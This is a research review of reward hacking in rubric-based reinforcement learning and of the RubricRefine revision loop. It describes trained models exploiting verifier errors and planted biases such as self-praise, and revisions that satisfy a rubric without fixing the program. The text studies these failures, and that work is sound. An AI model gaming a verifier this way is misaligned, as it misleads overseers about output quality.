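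Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the individual criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met at each checkpoint and counted those that three frontier models from different companies all rejected.

| Training verifier | Newly credited medical criteria rejected | Newly credited science criteria rejected |
|---|---|---|
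| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. A check at that point alone would not have shown how its errors would grow. The kinds of error hardly changed during training. GPT-4o-mini gave credit throughout when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required claim unstated, or was merely on the right topic. The policy (the model being trained) produced more answers that triggered these mistakes.

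Using a stronger training verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, did not fully solve the problem. Frontier judges who used the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to correctness or things it should avoid. So even if the verifier applied the rubric quite accurately, a high score would be a poor guide to quality.

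These studies compare judges with other judges, so part of the difference could reflect the judges' differing preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided some of this uncertainty by introducing a known bias. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on the total. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

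On a medical benchmark, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for one trained without a bonus. But two other biased models still did slightly better than the untrained one, so exploitation did not always cancel the benefit of training. Exploitation began by step 116 in the three runs where the feature was initially about equally common in good and bad answers. It took more than 450 steps in the two runs where the odds of finding the feature in a good answer were about half those for a bad answer. A planted flaw could therefore go unnoticed in a short run.

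Researchers have proposed several defenses. Yang and colleagues score each training step on a random part of the rubric, so that no single criterion is rewarded at every step. Dropping about half the criteria reduced the decline on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. Yu and colleagues let a language model extract values from an answer but use fixed code to check them wherever possible, and report fewer exploitable false approvals. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training. Even with these defenses, the verifier needs to be measured again on the trained model's outputs.

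### When revision helps and when it misleads

RubricRefine also revises outputs to satisfy a verifier, and its repair prompt instructs the generator to treat the verifier's feedback as binding. Yet top scores were more reliable for its revised programs than for unrevised drafts. The clearest case is travel planning, where the loop raised Gemma's success rate from 3% to 83%. The revisions must have repaired most of those programs, because a program that scored higher without being fixed would not have printed the stored answer.

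In the 100-output example, the reliability of a top score after revision depends on how many wrong outputs the revision repairs. Of the 50 outputs below the top score, 19 are right and 31 are wrong. Suppose one round of revision raises all 50 to the top score and keeps the right ones right. If it also repairs 25 of the wrong ones, 44 of the 50 revised outputs are right, or 88%, which is close to the 90% for outputs that got the top score without revision. If it repairs only 5 and makes the other 26 look right, 24 of the 50 are right, or 48%. In both cases every final output has the top score, so the score can no longer be used to pick out the failures.

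Revision should therefore help when fixing the program is the easiest way to satisfy the rubric. In LeVine and colleagues' hotel example, the generator could resolve the verifier's objection only by filtering out the hotels with pools. Revision is likely to mislead when the generator can satisfy a criterion without fixing anything, or when the criterion is wrong, as with the scrambled parameter names.

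Training also puts more optimisation pressure on the verifier than these revisions did. Nearly all of Gemma's tasks ended after at most one revision, and the generator carried nothing over from one task to the next. A policy in training gets hundreds of updates, and each can strengthen a shortcut that works across many prompts. The RubricRefine result is therefore good evidence about one or two rounds of revision with a fixed generator, but not about fifty rounds or a generator trained on the verifier's scores.

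LeVine and colleagues attribute the more reliable 10s to the verifier and the loop together. The base-rate calculation supports this, since a likely reason for the higher base rate is that revision repaired broken programs. A more direct test would be to measure the success rate of 10s separately for each round. If revision mainly repairs programs, second-round 10s should still have a high success rate, even though they come from tasks the first draft did not solve. If revision mainly hides faults, their success rate should drop sharply.

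### A verifier from another provider

A model that scores its own programs, as in the main experiments, may not detect its own mistakes, for instance because it misreads the documentation the same way when writing and when scoring. LeVine and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 as the generator with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier. The success rates in three trials were 0.896, 0.854 and 0.833 (mean 0.861). With GPT-4.1 in both roles, the mean over ten trials was 0.852.

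The difference of 0.009 could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.07. The other provider's verifier could be somewhat worse or noticeably better. LeVine and colleagues conclude only that the gain does not require a shared model. They acknowledge that one pairing cannot show whether a cheaper verifier would be good enough or whether other pairs of models would make correlated errors.

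Their reasoning about what the check should show is less convincing. They argue that if the loop's gain came from a model confirming its own work, a verifier from another provider would reduce it. But the benchmark compares the printed answer with a stored one, so self-approval cannot raise the success rate. A verifier that misses mistakes made by the same model would lower the rate by stopping the loop too early. Replacing that verifier should then improve the results, and three trials are too few to rule out an improvement of several points. Sonnet also does better than GPT-4.1 on these tasks in a single pass, so the swap changed both the verifier's provider and its ability.

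The check measured only final success. LeVine and colleagues do not report an AUROC, an ECE or the reliability of a score of 10 for this pairing, so we don't know whether Sonnet's scores for GPT-4.1's programs are better or worse calibrated than GPT-4.1's own. Models from different providers can also miss the same errors. Both verifiers read the same tool documentation, so any error in it would mislead both.

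## Does the calibration result show that the verifier's signal is informative?

On the four OpenAI models, a second round raises success by 0.17 and later rounds add almost nothing. LeVine and colleagues attribute this leveling-off to successful repair rather than to "revision fatigue", in which the generator runs out of useful changes. They first infer that the verifier's signal is informative, because outputs that scored 10 in the first round have a higher success rate. They then infer from this that the repairs worked.

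However, a score can be informative without the repair succeeding. The argument also leaves out a third explanation, that the verifier gives a 10 to some wrong programs and the loop never revises them.

### What first-round scores can show

A higher success rate at 10 makes the score informative by definition, at least for the programs measured and leaving chance aside.

LeVine and colleagues give no success rates for the first round alone, but their other figures limit how much more often drafts scoring 10 can work than lower-scoring drafts. The four OpenAI models finish at about 0.855 on average, so roughly 68% of their first drafts must work. About 35% of first drafts score 10. Even if all of those work, about half of the lower-scoring drafts work too. If only 87% of the drafts scoring 10 work, as with Gemma-4-26B, the share among lower-scoring drafts is 58%. A score below 10 is therefore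 weak evidence that a first draft is wrong.

Easy tasks could also produce the whole difference. With GPT-4.1, single-pass programs work 75% of the time on trade calculations and 60% of the time on the other three families combined. The 17 trade tasks make up 35% of the benchmark, the same as the share of GPT-4.1's tasks that end in the first round. A verifier that gave a 10 to every trade program and to no others, without reading any of them, would therefore match the reported stopping rate. The programs it scored 10 would work 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. GPT-4.1's verifier probably doesn't work this way, but the reported comparison cannot rule this out.

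The same check is more worrying for Gemma. Its single-pass programs work 3% of the time on travel planning and 71% of the time elsewhere. A score based only on whether a task was travel planning would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on those programs, while Gemma's rubric score reached 0.700 on unrevised drafts. The verifier may still have responded to the programs themselves. On DNA sequences, every unrevised draft that scored 10 was right, compared with a base rate of 75%, and the task family cannot explain that. For GPT-4.1, ranking programs by the success rates of all four families gives an AUROC of only 0.64, well below the 0.764 measured on programs from the loop. But tasks within a family also differ in difficulty, so a verifier that recognized easy tasks could do better than 0.64.

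*Variation in Verification* (2025) gives another reason to expect this problem. It tested 15 verifier models in three domains and found that they accepted correct answers more often on easier tasks, while difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Approvals are therefore concentrated on easy tasks, where more answers are correct and correct answers are more likely to be accepted.

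Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 get almost no 10s in the first round, then a 10 on almost every task in the second, so the top score is tied much more closely to the round than to whether the program works. If 74% of Sonnet's first drafts work, the same share as in a single pass, then about 88% of the 10s and 74% of the lower-scoring programs would work when both rounds are pooled. The top score would look informative, even though it barely separates working programs from failing ones within either round.

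LeVine and colleagues do not explain the 0%. Both models' first drafts may always miss some requirement of the scoring prompt, or a setting in the code may force one revision.

### From an informative score to successful repair

Suppose every program that scores 10 works and every other program fails, so the score is perfectly informative. By the second round, 91 of 100 tasks have reached a 10. On the other nine, the generator keeps writing the same broken program, so further revision doesn't help.

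The generator never revises a program that scores 10 in the first round, so the success rate of these programs is especially indirect evidence of how well it repairs others.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested models that could check and change their own first answers. A model's stated confidence predicted whether its first answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.74, close to the figures for RubricRefine's scores. But among wrong answers that the model changed, predictors based on its visible behavior were no better than chance at predicting which changes led to a right answer. A probe of the model's internal activations did better. Confidence in an answer is not a rubric score, but the result shows that a signal can predict whether an answer is correct without predicting whether a repair will succeed.

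The leveling-off is also weaker evidence about the generator than it first appears. By the end of the second round, 91% of GPT-4.1's tasks have stopped, so later rounds can change the outcome on at most 9% of tasks. The curve would be nearly flat from there even if the generator could repair every remaining fault. It would also flatten if a rule stopped 91% of tasks at random.

A curve can also level off because the feedback is poor. LeVine and colleagues tried up to five turns of Self-Debug, in which the model runs its code and gets back the output or error. About 64% of tasks succeeded on the first turn, and about 29% still failed after all five. RubricRefine achieved higher success with the same generators, so the generators had not reached their limit under Self-Debug and needed better feedback about what was wrong.

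"Signal" in the argument can mean the score or the accompanying comments. *CriticGen* (2026) suggests that the two can differ in quality. It trained a small model to score an answer against a rubric, give reasons, suggest changes and rewrite the answer. Leaving the reasons out of the training data reduced the rate of improved answers from 73.5% to 60.5%, and leaving out the suggestions reduced it to 61.6%. The other evaluation measures changed only slightly. A verifier could therefore become much less useful for repair while its scores stayed about as good, and a calibration test would not detect the loss.

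### Wrong programs that score 10

We can use the stopping rule to estimate how often the loop accepts a wrong program. A task that stops in the first or second round must have received a 10, because the loop cannot stop that early without one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails on 12% of tasks, and only 1% of its tasks run past the second round. Even if all of those fail, the other 11 percentage points of failure must come from programs that scored 10. The table shows the same subtraction for all seven models.

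| Model | Stop in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 or later | Final failures | Failures that scored 10, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33% | 57% | 7% | 2% | 14% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 52% | 6% | 4% | 14% | 4 points |
| o3-mini | 35% | 56% | 6% | 2% | 15% | 6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 56% | 6% | 2% | 15% | 6 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 31% | 66% | 4% | 0% | 15% | 11–12 points |
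| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 15% | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0% | 12% | 11 points |

LeVine and colleagues don't report the last column. It is calculated from their rounded figures, so each entry could be off by about a point. Gemma has a range because its percentages add up to 101. Subtracting the 97% of tasks that stop early leaves 3%, which gives a minimum of 12 points, while using the 4% listed for the third round gives 11. Tasks that run longer can also end with a wrong program that scores 10, so the true numbers may be higher.

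We can check the minimum against Gemma's measured calibration. Its scores of 10 were wrong 13% of the time, and about 97% of its tasks ended with a 10. This implies that about 12.6% of its tasks failed despite a top score, which agrees with the minimum.

For the last three models in the table, most of the remaining failures are these false stops, which the verifier approved. Exhausted revision can explain at most 1 of Sonnet's 12 points and 3 or 4 of Gemma's 15, so LeVine and colleagues are probably right that exhaustion is not the main reason these models stop improving. For GPT-4.1, up to 9 of the 15 points could come from tasks on which the generator tried again and failed.

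Trade calculations account for 59% of GPT-4.1's remaining failures. It fails on 25% of these 17 tasks, or 4.25 per trial, out of about 7.2 failures across the benchmark. The stopping data do not show whether these are false stops, because about 4.3 of GPT-4.1's tasks per trial run past the second round, and these could include every trade failure. A stopping table for each family would show which failures are false stops.

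On trade tasks, o3-mini succeeds less often when the loop may run beyond two rounds. The algorithm replaces an earlier program with a later one only if the later one scores higher, so the verifier must sometimes have scored a wrong program above a right one for the same task. The fall in success also means that the generator was still changing its code, which counts against exhaustion. But few tasks run that long, so the fall may be due to a handful of programs.

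Some of the paper's counts do not fit together, which limits how far these calculations can go.

- The appendix says that tasks stopping in the first two rounds reach a 10 in "nearly all cases". The algorithm as printed allows no exceptions. Any exceptions would lower the minimums in the table.
- The calibration samples for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 have 240 programs each, which is five for each of 48 tasks. With early stopping, the loop writes fewer than two per task on average. The sample might instead contain one program per task from five trials, and it matters whether those were first drafts or final programs.
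- Ten trials with Gemma should produce about 830 programs, including about 466 that score 10. The reported numbers are 580 and 329. Both are about 70% of the expected figure, so LeVine and colleagues may have used a 70% subset.
- The main text describes the Qwen and Sonnet data as partial, with three or four matched trials, while the appendix tables give ten. With fewer trials, the failure rates for these two models would be less certain. Qwen's success rate is also 0.85 in the main results but 0.84 when averaged over the tasks in the four families, which would raise its minimum to 13 points.

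### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest test uses the programs that LeVine and colleagues saved from every round. They could count how many tasks went from wrong to right between rounds and how many went from right to wrong. The reported gain of 0.17 is only the difference between the two, so revision could have repaired 17 programs in every hundred and broken none, or repaired 25 and broken 8.

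The saved programs would also allow a fairer test of the score. Ten trials give ten first drafts for each task, so the scores of correct and incorrect first drafts could be compared within a task. This would hold difficulty and round number fixed, which the pooled calibration data do not. If correct drafts still scored higher, neither easier tasks nor later rounds could explain the difference.

A second experiment would force another revision after a program scores 10. If the loop has been stopping too early, this should correct some of the wrong programs. However, a program that scores 10 has normally passed every item on the rubric, so the feedback would give the generator nothing to fix. Researchers could write a new rubric or use another model as the verifier. They could also send a message with no diagnosis, as *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*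 (2026) did in a training experiment, where the message said only that the solution contained errors and should be redone.

Forced revision could also break working programs. Suppose it repaired 30% of the faulty programs among Gemma's 10s and broke 5% of the working ones. It would gain 3.9 programs per hundred and lose 4.4, so success would fall slightly even though many of the early stops had been mistakes. Researchers should therefore report repairs and breakages separately.

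*iFlip* (2026) includes a version of this test in another task, where a model edits a text to change the label a classifier gives it. One comparison removes early stopping. However, the paper's measure of repeated revision counts an example as solved if any attempt within the limit succeeds. That number never falls as the limit rises, so it would not show the cases that matter here, in which further revision breaks an output that had already succeeded.

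A third experiment would replace the verifier's comments with comments of the same length and format on a different task. If success rose as much as with the real comments, the benefit would come from having another try. *iFlip* includes similar controls, with no feedback, random feedback and feedback about the least relevant words. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) is a good model for the design because its translator revises the same first translation under every version of the feedback.

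LeVine and colleagues report results close to this. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its own draft freely and revises it, averaged 0.64 over the seven models, hardly better than a single pass. The RubricRefine loop averaged 0.78 with one fixed rubric for every task and 0.86 with a rubric written for each task. In a separate test, they removed the rules about call signatures from the prompts, and success fell by 0.146 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.058 with GPT-4o.

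These comparisons are better evidence than the success rate of first-round 10s that RubricRefine's feedback carries useful information. They measure whether programs improve, and changing only the feedback system makes a large difference on the same tasks. But they do not isolate the effect of the verifier's findings, because the generator also sees the rubric and could follow it as instructions. Giving the generator the right rubric with comments from a different task would separate the effect of the findings from that of the rubric.

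This comparison of feedback would still not show whether a failure came from bad comments or from a generator that could not use good ones. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) addresses this problem for text revision by giving different models the same draft and a complete, exact list of violations. It also measures the next revision and final success separately, because a model can respond to feedback without finishing the task. For RubricRefine, researchers could write correct feedback by hand for the programs that never reach a 10. If the generator still failed, exhausted revision would be the better explanation for those tasks.

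The last experiment would hide the generator's program from the verifier, which would use only the task, the tool documentation and the rubric to predict whether the program works. The difference between its AUROC and that of the normal verifier would show how much reading the program improves the predictions.

Three studies have made this kind of comparison for answers to questions. *LLM Microscope* (2025) asks a model for its confidence before and after it writes an answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one predictor on the prompt without the response. *No Answer Needed* (2025) predicts accuracy from the model's internal state after it reads the question, and compares this with classifiers that see only a numerical representation of the question's text. None of them tests rubric scores for programs. Applying their method to RubricRefine would need a separate predictor for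 each generator, since travel planning is hard for Gemma but not for Sonnet.
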